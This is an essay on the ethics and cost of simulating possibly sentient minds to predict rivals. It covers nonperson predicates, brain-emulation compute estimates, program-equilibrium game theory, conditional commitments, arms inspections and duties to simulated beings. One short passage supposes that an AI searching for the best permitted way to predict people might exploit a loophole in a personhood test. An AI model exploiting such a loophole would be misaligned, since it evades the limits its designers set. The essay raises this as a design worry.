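The number of suffering subroutines would depend on how simple a program can be and still suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes, few subroutines may suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, an actor indifferent to their suffering could create enormous numbers of them without modelling any people.

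### A test that never clears a person

Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 that an AI should check its models with a "nonperson predicate" before running them. This test must return 1 for every program that is a person and may return either 1 or 0 for any other program. A result of 0 therefore means the program is definitely not a person, while 1 means only that it might be.

The test may flag harmless models but must not clear a model that contains people, because the second error can do far more harm. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 candidate models, 10 of which contain people. A cautious test flags 4,000, including those 10, and clears the other 6,000. It is wrong about 3,990 models, but the ministry can use the 6,000 without creating anyone. A second test makes only two errors, flagging one harmless model and clearing one that contains a person. It is far more accurate by the usual measure, but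 the ministry might then run the wrongly cleared model a million times, creating a person each time.

This design also lets an AI combine tests. If several tests each meet Yudkowsky's condition, a 0 from any of them clears a program. He hoped that simple tests would quickly clear most of the models an AI needs, leaving harder tests for models of actual people.

In "Nonperson Predicates", Eliezer Yudkowsky looks for a test that could clear a program as containing no person, without ever clearing one that does, and says he has no nontrivial ones. A test that flags every program would never clear a person by mistake, but it would also forbid every weather forecast. A useful test has to clear some programs that are complex enough to predict people. To do that safely, its designer has to know of something every person must have, so that its absence proves nobody is there. Theories of consciousness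 disagree about what that is. Biological naturalism would clear every program on an ordinary computer, and if it is wrong, a test based on it would also clear programs that contain people.

Arbital adds that it isn't safe to approve programs by type. A model of gravity with enough orbiting bodies could in principle encode a computer that runs a person. Nobody would build this by accident, but an AI searching for the best permitted way to predict people might find a loophole like this. Running a program to check whether it is conscious isn't safe either, because any person in it would already exist by then. Asking an advanced AI to solve the problem might fail for a similar reason, since it might simulate people thinking about consciousness to find out what they would conclude.

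A commenter on the Arbital article considers this too pessimistic, arguing that an AI with only a rough idea of what its designers would object to could avoid the worst cases and ask them about doubtful ones, without a finished theory of consciousness. The reply is that if the AI picks the most accurate model of a person that a rough definition of personhood allows, that model is unusually likely to be a person the definition fails to cover. This is a serious worry for a superintelligence that searches through trillions of models, but less so for a ministry whose engineers choose among ten by hand and could start with demand curves and tables of past behaviour.

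Even a perfect nonperson predicate could clear a program that suffers if "person" meant only a being like an adult human. A program with the feelings of a frightened dog, for example, would not count as a person.

### Not knowing, and not wanting to know

For now, a simulator could easily create sentient beings without realising it. Its engineers would see better forecasts after they gave the simulated ministers richer memories and emotions, but the forecasts would not show whether the ministers had become sentient. Arbital warns against treating this uncertainty as evidence that the simulation contains no sentient beings.

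Asking the simulated ministers whether they feel anything wouldn't settle the question either. An accurate model of a frightened man will report fear whether or not it feels any, and Aunt Bertha's lookup table would do the same if she were frightened. The simulator can therefore dismiss any complaint as the output expected from an accurate model. The simulator could also train the models not to complain.

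A simulator can have a financial reason not to investigate whether its model is sentient, whatever it might owe to beings that are possibly sentient. Suppose a ministry would gain 30 units from using a model that has a 10% chance of being sentient, and a study could settle the question for certain. If the ministry doesn't care about the beings, it would use the model whatever the study found, so it has no reason to pay for one. If it does care, and counts their suffering as a loss of 200 units, using the model without the study is worth 30 − 20 = 10 units on average. With the study, it would use the model only if it isn't sentient, which is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 units on average, so it should be willing to pay up to 17 units for the study.

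Now suppose the ministry cares only about sanctions, which would mean a loss of 100 units if anyone could prove that the model was sentient. Without a study, nobody can prove it, so the ministry gains 30. If it commissions a study and the results become public, it has a 10% chance of having to give up the model, which lowers its average gain to 27. It would therefore not commission the study even if the study were free.

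## What detail costs in computation and data

A ministry has to pay for the added computation that its simulated ministers require, even if it neither knows nor cares whether they feel anything. This cost is *C* in the rule for the simulator's accounts. Published estimates of the computation needed to simulate one human brain differ by a factor of about 10^30, mostly because nobody knows how much of the brain's biology a model has to include.

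### How much computation a brain takes

Bostrom's simulation paper estimates in two ways how much computation it takes to simulate a human brain. Engineers have reproduced one function of the retina, sharpening contrast, in software, and scaling up from that gives about 10¹⁴ operations per second for a whole brain. Counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. He thinks the simulated world adds little, because a person's senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second and the program can leave out whatever nobody is observing.

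He multiplies these figures by 100 billion people living 50 years each and reports a total of 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for all of human history. (The product is actually about ten times larger, but he allows for errors of several orders of magnitude.) He also cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could do 10⁴² operations per second, which would let it rerun the mental life of everyone who has ever lived in well under a thousandth of a second.

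In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) finds it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second are enough to perform any task a brain can perform. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. He reviews one calculation that multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and by one signal per second, which gives 10¹⁵ operations per second if each signal counts as one operation.

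Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. He also excludes consciousness from his question, so his figures are not estimates of what a sentient model would need.

Finer biological detail raises the figure quickly. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a roadmap for brain emulation at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It sets out eleven levels of detail, and these are its estimates for five of them:

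| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Each neuron's firing and the state of its connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrical state of each small compartment of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion |

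These figures are rough. Carlsmith notes that the 10¹⁸ figure doesn't seem to fit the method used for the other rows, and its inputs do multiply to 10¹⁹. In an informal poll at the workshop that fed into the roadmap, most participants expected an emulation to need something between the second and fourth rows. One participant, John Fiala, thought that capturing the differences between individual brains would take at least the second row, and others thought at least the third. So 10¹⁵ operations per second may be enough for a model with a person's general abilities, but a copy of one particular rival would probably need at least a thousand times more.

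All of this assumes that below some level the details stop mattering, just as the exact voltages in a calculator don't affect the sum. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap gives turbulence as an example of a system with no such level. If brains are like that too, emulating one is not feasible.

### A thousand leaders for a year

Take the cheapest row of the table, and a simulator who wants to follow the thousand most influential people in a rival state for a year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so one run takes

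1,000 × (3 × 10⁷) × 10¹⁵ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

An ensemble of 10,000 runs takes 3 × 10²⁹ operations. A machine that does 10¹⁸ operations per second, comparable to today's largest supercomputers, would need about 10,000 years. Bostrom's planetary computer would use less than a trillionth of a second of its capacity.

More machines would shorten the wait. According to Carlsmith, a processor that did about 10¹⁴ operations per second cost roughly $10,000 in 2020. At that price, enough processors to finish the ensemble in one year would cost about $1 trillion, not including memory or electricity.

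Smaller simulations need much less computation. The same supercomputer could run a five-hour meeting of a twenty-person cabinet 100 times in ten hours. But 100 runs of the cabinet's next two weeks would take four weeks, by which time a two-week crisis would be over. Simulating a whole population is impractical, since one simulated second with 50 million people would take 14 hours. Anyone running simulations on today's machines therefore has a strong reason to limit brain-like detail to a few people and short scenes.

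Simulating the rival's computers could require still more computation. Bostrom points out that a simulation may have to reproduce computers down to their individual logic elements, and that simulating machines might one day take more computation than simulating nervous systems. If the thousand leaders relied on one supercomputer as fast as the simulator's, reproducing its work would take as much computation as reproducing all their brains.

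Brain simulations also run far less efficiently than these sums assume. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ran a network the size of a human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. It sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the processors it used. Much of the work in such a simulation is fetching scattered data and sending tiny messages between processors, with little arithmetic for each item. If the thousand leaders' brains ran as inefficiently, the 10,000 years would become nearly a million.

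Memory was a limit too. The network needed the memory of at least 4,608 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), so the whole supercomputer could hold only four such brains at once. Bostrom assumed in 2003 that memory would be no tighter a constraint than processing power. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized brains are now memory and the connections between processors.

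### The price of a humane ending

In the estimates so far, each run stops as soon as the simulator has its forecast. Some of Banks's civilizations would instead let the inhabitants live on. Continuing each of the 10,000 runs for fifty more years would add fifty times the original computation, or about 1.5 × 10³¹ operations. The supercomputer would need another half a million years, but the planetary computer would still need only a tiny fraction of a second.

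On a fixed budget, a ministry that gave its simulated beings a retirement after each run would get less accurate results. A budget that covers 10,000 runs ending in deletion would cover only about 200 ending in fifty years of retirement, and the sampling error would be about seven times as large. A ministry that had to promise such a retirement might avoid sentient models altogether.

A pleasant retirement would also need better surroundings. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap distinguishes an adequate environment, roughly a video game with sight and sound, from one that convinces all the senses. It suggests that convincing surroundings may be necessary only for the long-term mental well-being of the emulated people, and estimates that they would take several hundred trillion operations per second. That is negligible if a brain emulation takes 10²² operations per second, but if it takes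 10¹⁵, the surroundings could add a third or more to the computation, unless people shared some of the scenery.

Storing people takes far fewer resources than running them, and the simulator could restart them when computation was cheaper. The ensemble contains 10 million people, counting every copy, and at 50 terabytes each they would fill half a zettabyte (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). They could take much less space, because the copies all start as the same thousand people and differ only by a year of experience. The simulator could save even more space by keeping only the starting point and the random numbers of each run, from which the program could recreate exactly the same people. But recreating them would require running their year again, including anything they suffered in it.

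### What more computation cannot supply

Even with a planetary computer, a simulator would lack the data to emulate the rival president's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. A true emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. The same is true of a president's speeches and intercepted calls, though they may still be enough to predict some of his decisions.

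A scan of his brain would contain much more, but technicians can currently map only dead brains synapse by synapse. They fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The largest human sample so far is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells.

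The images of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression. Recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron, down from an estimated $16,500 in the original project on a tiny worm. At that rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion to map. The figure would probably be higher with current methods, because mammals' neurons are large and hard to trace.

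A complete wiring map would still leave out much of what determines how a brain behaves. Most maps contain little information about the molecules that affect the strength of each connection. Researchers could fill some of these gaps by recording the living brain, but no method yet records more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once with enough precision to see each signal. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore describe today's models as "severely data-constrained".

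The best results come from very small animals. Models of the worm reproduce some simple behaviours, and models based on the fruit fly's wiring have predicted how its circuits respond during feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and looks for food. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that Eon's chief executive then announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly".

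Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more modestly describes the fly as a work in progress. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* rejects the claim and calls for agreed tests for whether an emulation has succeeded. According to M2's *Flies In The Machine*, the model's connections don't change with experience, so it can't form long-term memories. Eon's next target, a mouse, has about 560 times as many neurons.

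CerebroSim is as large as a human brain but isn't a copy of any particular person's. Feng and colleagues built it to study resting activity in healthy and epileptic brains. They used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each region and the strength of the links between regions. They drew the strengths and delays of individual connections at random and kept the connections fixed throughout.

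Their program can also save memory by regenerating connections from random numbers whenever it needs them, instead of storing them. This works only because the connections were random. A minister's connections hold his memories, and no random number generator would reproduce them, so a simulator would have to measure and store them all.

A model with missing data is less accurate, but it can still be sentient. A simulator might scan a donor's brain, fill the gaps with typical values and get a conscious person who knows nothing about the rival cabinet. It could ask this person to play the foreign president, as analysts do in wargames, but it would be using the computation an emulation requires to get the kind of guess an analyst could make. A well-informed simulator would have little reason to do that. One that overestimated the quality of its data might create many such people and learn almost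 nothing about its rival.

Data is much less of an obstacle if the rival is a program, because a stolen copy of its files could contain everything that a brain scan would have to measure in a human.

### How long cost will hold simulators back

Estimates of when computation will become cheap enough depend on which price trend one uses. In 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years, based on supercomputer trends, or every 6.4 years, on its most cautious estimate for ordinary computers. On the faster trend, $1 million would have bought 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2019. At Carlsmith's 2020 price, the same computing power would have cost about $100 million, so the forecast was too optimistic by a factor of about a hundred.

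Even the slower trend would weaken the restraint within a generation. After about 26 years, the money that now buys a machine running 10¹⁸ operations per second would buy one ten thousand times as fast, and the thousand-leader ensemble would take one year to run instead of 10,000. If each brain needs 10²² operations per second, reaching that point would take about 45 years longer. The trend may not last that long, and cheaper arithmetic won't help much if memory remains the bottleneck.

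Even if computation is plentiful, a simulator could use it for things other than detail. If a coarse model of the same thousand leaders took 10¹⁵ operations per run, the simulator could run it 30 billion times with the computation needed for one detailed run. Most of those repeats would be wasted, because more runs don't remove a model's bias. The simulator could instead try thousands of coarse models, each based on a different theory of what the rival wants, or study other rivals and other plans. A ministry that isn't sure whether the rival cabinet is frightened, greedy or divided would often find this more useful than simulating one version of the cabinet in great detail.

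This restraint lasts as long as the simulator has more useful questions for coarse simulations than computing power to answer them. The owner of a planetary computer might run out of such questions, since the thousand-leader ensemble would use only about one part in 10²⁰ of the machine's capacity for a year. Even a very small gain in accuracy could then justify a sentient model of a leadership. Computing power would be a constraint again only for far more ambitious simulations. Simulating a single brain in real time at the level of individual molecules, for example, would take ten planetary computers.

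## Reading a rival's code and making commitments instead of simulating

A rival that wants a ministry's trust can offer evidence of what it will do. A government can sign a treaty and admit inspectors, and a company can publish the code of the software that negotiates for it. If the ministry can predict the rival's actions from this evidence, it doesn't need to simulate the rival's mind, which saves computation.

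### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

Trust is hard to establish in the prisoner's dilemma. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes a simple version in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, in which each player can either take 1 or give the other player 3. Suppose two countries each hold a stock of medicine that the other needs more. Keeping the stock is worth 1 to its owner, and sending it is worth 3 to the other country. Game theorists call sending it cooperating and keeping it defecting. The payoffs, with one's own country first, are:

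| | Other country cooperates | Other country defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other country does. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose each country must leave its decision to a program that can read the other country's program before acting. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. If both countries submit this program, both get 3. A country that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Both countries submitting this program is therefore a program equilibrium, an equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of acts. In *Program equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge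 (2011) credit the concept to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard.

Comparing two files doesn't involve running either of them, so two AI agents could reach this agreement without anyone simulating them, even if they were sentient.

Tennenholtz proves that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure even if all the others tried to hurt it. Some of these outcomes are unfair. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the country that always cooperates gets 1.8 on average and the other gets 3.4. The worse-off country accepts this because the other's program would otherwise always defect, leaving it with 1 at most. Mutual defection also remains possible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that players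 can reproduce any equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that ignore each other's code.

Cooperating only with exact copies is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that changing a comment, which has no effect on what a program does, would make two such programs defect against each other. Writing one in C++ and the other in Python would do the same. Countries could avoid this by agreeing on the exact code beforehand, but that is difficult if they write their programs years apart and need them to do many other things.

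Looser text comparisons are easy to fool. In one tournament that Oesterheld recalls, many programs checked whether an opponent's code contained particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It could, for example, search for a mathematical proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate", and cooperate if it finds one. The proof is easy to find against a copy of itself, because both halves of the statement describe the same program. An extra space or a rearranged line in the copy makes the proof only slightly longer.

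*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more demanding program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. If its proof system is sound, it never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can exploit it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each one's proof seems to depend on the other's, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, including him, got the answer wrong at first.

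In fact, both cooperate. Let *S* be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". Anyone who reads the code can prove that if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true, because each program cooperates once it has a proof that the other does. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of *S*, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. So a proof of *S* exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

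The designers have to choose the right statement for the programs to try to prove. If each program instead cooperated unless it found a proof that the other defects, the same theorem would lead both to defect.

Barasz and colleagues' main argument allows proofs of any length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed number of characters. Two such programs still cooperate if their limits are large enough, and the limits don't have to be the same.

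FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could get a payoff of 4 by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators.

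Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting unconditional cooperators is wise. A player might choose at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with those who treat unconditional cooperators well. Anyone who exploits unconditional cooperators would then get no cooperation from the stricter program.

### Cooperating by running the other program

Proofs are of little use if nobody can understand the opponent's code well enough to prove anything about it. A program could instead run its opponent and copy the result. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on without end, so neither reaches a decision.

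Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses a small random element to keep programs that simulate each other from running forever. His program cooperates with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. He compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. When two of these "grounded" programs meet, each run has a probability *ε* of being the last, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. The last program cooperates and each program before it copies that choice, so both players cooperate.

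A chain has 1/*ε* runs on average. If *ε* is 0.1, each player's decision takes ten runs on average, one real and nine simulated, so the two players together run an average of 18 simulations.

A larger *ε* means fewer simulations but makes the program easier to exploit. An opponent that always defects gets a payoff of 4 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 3*ε*.

| *ε* | Simulated runs per player when two grounded programs meet | Average payoff to an opponent that always defects | Grounded program's average payoff against it |
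|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Honest cooperation yields a payoff of 3, so defecting yields more only when *ε* exceeds 2/3. A country that cared about simulated beings could choose an *ε* of 0.5, and two such countries would run only two simulations between them instead of 18. But it would lose more whenever it met a program that always defects.

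The grounded program is a few lines long, so running it would presumably not create anyone who could suffer. The moral problem arises if a much larger agent uses this rule and can't reach any decision without running a sentient mind. Even then, the agents could avoid some runs. Oesterheld suggests that a program could analyse the code first. If the analysis showed that both sides were using the grounded rule, it would follow that every possible chain ends in cooperation, and the program would not have to run any of them.

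Some bargains need more simulation. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which an investor has $3 and can keep it or send it to a partner. Sending it turns it into $6, and the partner can keep everything or return $4. Suppose the investor simulates the partner once and sends the money only if the simulated partner is fair. A partner who is fair with probability *p* then expects

*p* × [2*p* + 6(1 − *p*)] = 6*p* − 4*p*²

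dollars. This is highest, at $2.25, when *p* is 3/4, so the partner does best by cheating a quarter of the time. If the investor runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the partner expects 6*p*² − 4*p*³ dollars. This is highest, at $2, when *p* is 1, so complete honesty is the best policy. A sentient partner would have to exist in two simulations instead of one to make this bargain safe.

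With three or more players, a program may also have to identify who defected first. If it simulates only one ally and that ally defects, it can't determine whether the ally defected first or is punishing someone else. Cooper and colleagues' programs therefore simulate everyone. If the programs use a shared source of random numbers, they can support any achievable outcome that gives each player strictly more than it could secure if the others worked against it. With three players, an *ε* of 0.1 and stored results, each player's decision would require an average of 27 distinct simulated runs.

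Without shared random numbers, simulation achieves less. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate, but a lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone is guaranteed 9. A pirate could defect only when its own chain of simulations happens to be long, and the others would notice only if their chains were longer still. Cooper and colleagues prove that this prevents programs that rely on simulation alone from guaranteeing full cooperation, although programs that compare text could guarantee it.

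### When a proof can take the place of a simulation

Suppose a rival's AI agent thinks about every offer for an hour, but its code then makes it honour any treaty it has signed, whatever it concluded. An engineer could prove from that last instruction that the agent will honour the treaty, without simulating the hour of thought. Because the proof is certain, a simulation would add no accuracy, so *A*, the value of the added accuracy in the rule for the simulator's books, is zero.

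Suppose an agent is programmed to think for an hour and then act on its conclusion. To prove what it will do, a rival would have to establish what it will conclude, and there may be no shorter way than following its thinking step by step. It is then unclear whether constructing the proof differs much from running the mind. A proof is more clearly a substitute for simulation when the designers keep the agent's promises separate from the rest of its thinking, which they have reason to do if they want others to trust it.

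Cooper and colleagues point out that proving anything about a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Publishing such a network's code wouldn't help a rival prove what it will do, but it would let the rival run an exact copy. The rival wouldn't be held back by a lack of data, as someone trying to simulate a human president would be. If the network were sentient, transparency could therefore lead to more simulated suffering. A company that wanted to prevent this could give inspectors supervised access to the code instead of a copy.

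Proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the proof-based FairBot can prove that a simulation-based grounded program will copy its cooperation, so both cooperate. PrudentBot also cooperates if it is written to tolerate the small chance that a grounded program cooperates with a defector. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself defects against all of them.

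Pairing a grounded program with FairBot takes far less simulation than pairing two grounded programs. At an *ε* of 0.1, the grounded program has a 90% chance of running FairBot once, while FairBot searches for a proof without running any simulations. The average number of simulated runs falls from 18 to 0.9. A single country could therefore spare most of the simulated beings by using an agent that searches for proofs, even if its partner still relied on simulation. This would work only if the partner's code was simple enough to prove things about.

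### Conditional commitments

Players who can't read each other's code can still bind themselves in advance. A promise by one side alone doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because if one country commits to sending its medicine whatever happens, the other does best by keeping its own. Conditional promises can work, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a version that Adam Kalai and three co-authors proposed in 2010, in which players commit to acts that depend on the other players' commitments. Kalai and his co-authors' "commitment folk theorem" extends Tennenholtz's conclusion to such promises in two-player games. The promises can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, and either player may decline to commit.

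Legal contracts are a familiar kind of conditional commitment, since each party has to perform only if the other does. Price-matching guarantees are another. According to *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, these guarantees can make it best for every seller to charge the monopoly price. If two shops promise to match each other's prices, neither can attract the other's customers with a discount, so neither has a reason to offer one. The shops gain at their customers' expense, and commitments between powerful states could similarly harm everyone else.

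A commitment can also replace a prediction. Suppose each country in the medicine example deposits 2 units with a neutral bank and forfeits them if it keeps its stock. Defecting now yields 2 instead of 4 if the other country cooperates, and −1 instead of 1 if it doesn't. Each country does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and neither has to know how the other's ministers think. But both have to trust the bank, and a government that expects to win a war may not care about losing its deposit.

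Commitments can also clash. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and before talks begin each commits to fight unless it gets at least 60. Their demands add up to 120, so they go to war, although both would have preferred an even split. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* lists incompatibility as one drawback of conditional commitments. The danger is greatest if each side rushes to commit before it knows what the other has done, hoping to force the other to give way.

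Oesterheld suggests a softer response to an unfair demand: staying fairly cooperative but punishing the demand enough to make it unprofitable. Suppose war would be worth 20 to each state, and one of them considers 50 a fair share. It could accept a demand for 60 with probability just under 75% and otherwise fight. The other state would then expect slightly less than 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50, so it would do better by asking for 50. If it made the unfair demand anyway, the states would go to war about a quarter of the time instead of every time.

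### Disclosing some secrets and keeping others

Private information can cause a war even if both sides would keep any promise they made. Suppose a ministry claims a province worth 100 from a neighbour whose army is equally likely to be strong or weak. War would cost each side 15. The ministry would have a 70% chance of winning against a weak army and a 30% chance against a strong one. A weak neighbour would therefore give up to 85 to avoid war, but a strong one would give up only 45.

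If the ministry demands 45, it gets 45 for certain. If it demands 85, a weak neighbour gives it 85 and a strong one fights a war that is worth 15 to the ministry, for an average of 50. It therefore demands 85, and half the time there is a war. The ministry might simulate the neighbour's generals to find out how strong they believe their army is. If a strong neighbour could prove its strength instead, the two could agree that the ministry gets 30 and the neighbour keeps 70. Each would be 15 better off than in a war.

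The neighbour might have to prove its strength by showing where its missile batteries are, and the ministry could use that information to destroy them. So the neighbour would want the ministry to commit to the settlement first. In 2023, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proved that, under certain conditions, agents can remove the losses that private information causes by disclosing it on condition that others have made suitable commitments.

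Their method still relies on simulation, so it would mean running copies of the agents. As Cooper and colleagues describe it, each program has a small probability of following the agreed plan outright. Otherwise, it simulates all the others and follows the plan only if they do, punishing any program that deviates. A shared device makes all the simulations stop at the same depth. The method could let agents reveal only the facts they need to.

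Disclosure also hurts weak countries. Once strong countries can prove their strength, a country that stays silent reveals that it is weak. If the ministry would otherwise have played safe and demanded only 45, disclosure would make a weak neighbour lose another 40, so the neighbour would have good reason to oppose any system of inspection.

Code is particularly hard to disclose in part. A file that proves a missile-defence program will never fire first may also reveal which incoming missiles it would miss. Oesterheld notes that firms whose programs trade against each other on the stock market usually don't want to reveal how those programs work, because one side's gain is largely the other's loss. A company might publish its negotiating software to win partners but keep its trading software secret.

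### States and weapons inspections

People have no source code, and states have only a rough equivalent. Oesterheld mentions constitutions, laws and standing policies such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists, which other governments can use to partly predict how a state will decide. But a government can break its own laws, and in a crisis its decision may depend on a few people whose thinking no law describes. Populations are harder still, because nobody can sign a treaty on behalf of a million depositors about when they will withdraw their savings. Someone who wants to forecast a bank run or the fall of a city therefore can't replace their model by inspecting anyone's code.

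Even if the rival is a program, the ministry has to know that the published code is the code that is running, and the rival has to let the ministry check. The closest existing practice is arms control. Under the New START treaty, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia limited themselves to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. They exchanged detailed data on their missiles and bombers, and each could inspect sites on the other's territory up to 18 times a year. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose a missile to check. The hosts could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

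The two countries carried out 328 inspections, which let each check the other's declarations much better than satellite photographs could. Inspections could therefore replace a simulation of the rival's arsenal. But an inspector who counted four warheads on a missile learned nothing about whether the president would fire it, so each government still relied on its analysts, its spies and its own models of the other side's leaders to judge that.

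It also lasted only as long as both governments consented. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia refused to readmit American inspectors in August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The United States then stopped sharing most of its own data, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Each side could still count missile silos by satellite but had to estimate how many warheads were on the missiles inside.

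## Ethical norms, law and reputation as restraints

Unlike arms inspections, which protect the governments that agree to them, a rule against simulating sentient beings would protect beings who have no government and can't reach anyone outside the computer. Such a rule could still restrain a simulator. If the simulator accepts the moral reasons behind the rule, *W*, the weight it gives to the beings' welfare, goes up. If it doesn't, it may still fear *S*, the sanctions from others.

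### What a simulator owes the people it creates

The strictest view is that nobody should create sentient beings in order to use them. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) offer a supporting argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. They say that anyone who gives an artificial mind less moral consideration than a human one must name a relevant difference, and that only psychological and social differences count. A government may not lock up twenty citizens and starve them to learn how a besieged cabinet behaves, and it is hard to see why it may do this to simulated ministers if they think and feel as people do.

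Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that creators owe their creations more than they owe to human strangers. They compare someone who runs a simulated world to a god, because that person can adjust the inhabitants' minds, send them disasters and return to a saved point. Such a god, they say, probably has a duty to ensure that the inhabitants don't suffer needlessly. A ministry simulating a siege could reply that the suffering is needed to find out what hunger does, but few people would accept that defence of an experiment on people who hadn't agreed to it.

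Consent is hard to get, since a simulated general who knows that the siege is an experiment may act differently. A ministry could ask a volunteer, copy his mind and erase the copies' memory of the conversation. The copies would then starve in the siege, and the volunteer would not. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds, because someone could engineer a mind to consent or mass-produce copies of one unusually compliant individual.

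A more permissive view allows a simulator to create people if their lives are worth living and nobody cuts them short. This is close to what most people expect of parents. Bostrom and Shulman want digital minds to spend the overwhelming portion of their time above the point where experience turns from bad to good, and no time far below it. Suppose a ministry simulates a two-week siege, then gives the simulated people fifty years of pleasant retirement. The siege takes up less than 0.1% of each life, so the lives could be good overall, but two weeks of starvation would break the rule against spending any time far below that point.

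Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument suggests that it would matter if the ministry skipped the retirement and deleted everyone painlessly. They imagine a human-like robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years its owner would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription, and he argues that the robot owes him its life and should be grateful for the time it had. They compare him to parents who painlessly kill their happy nine-year-old to save money for a boat. The parents would never have had the child if they had expected to support him until he was eighteen, but that doesn't excuse them. Schwitzgebel and Garza think creating a human-like AI is about as serious and irrevocable a decision as having a child.

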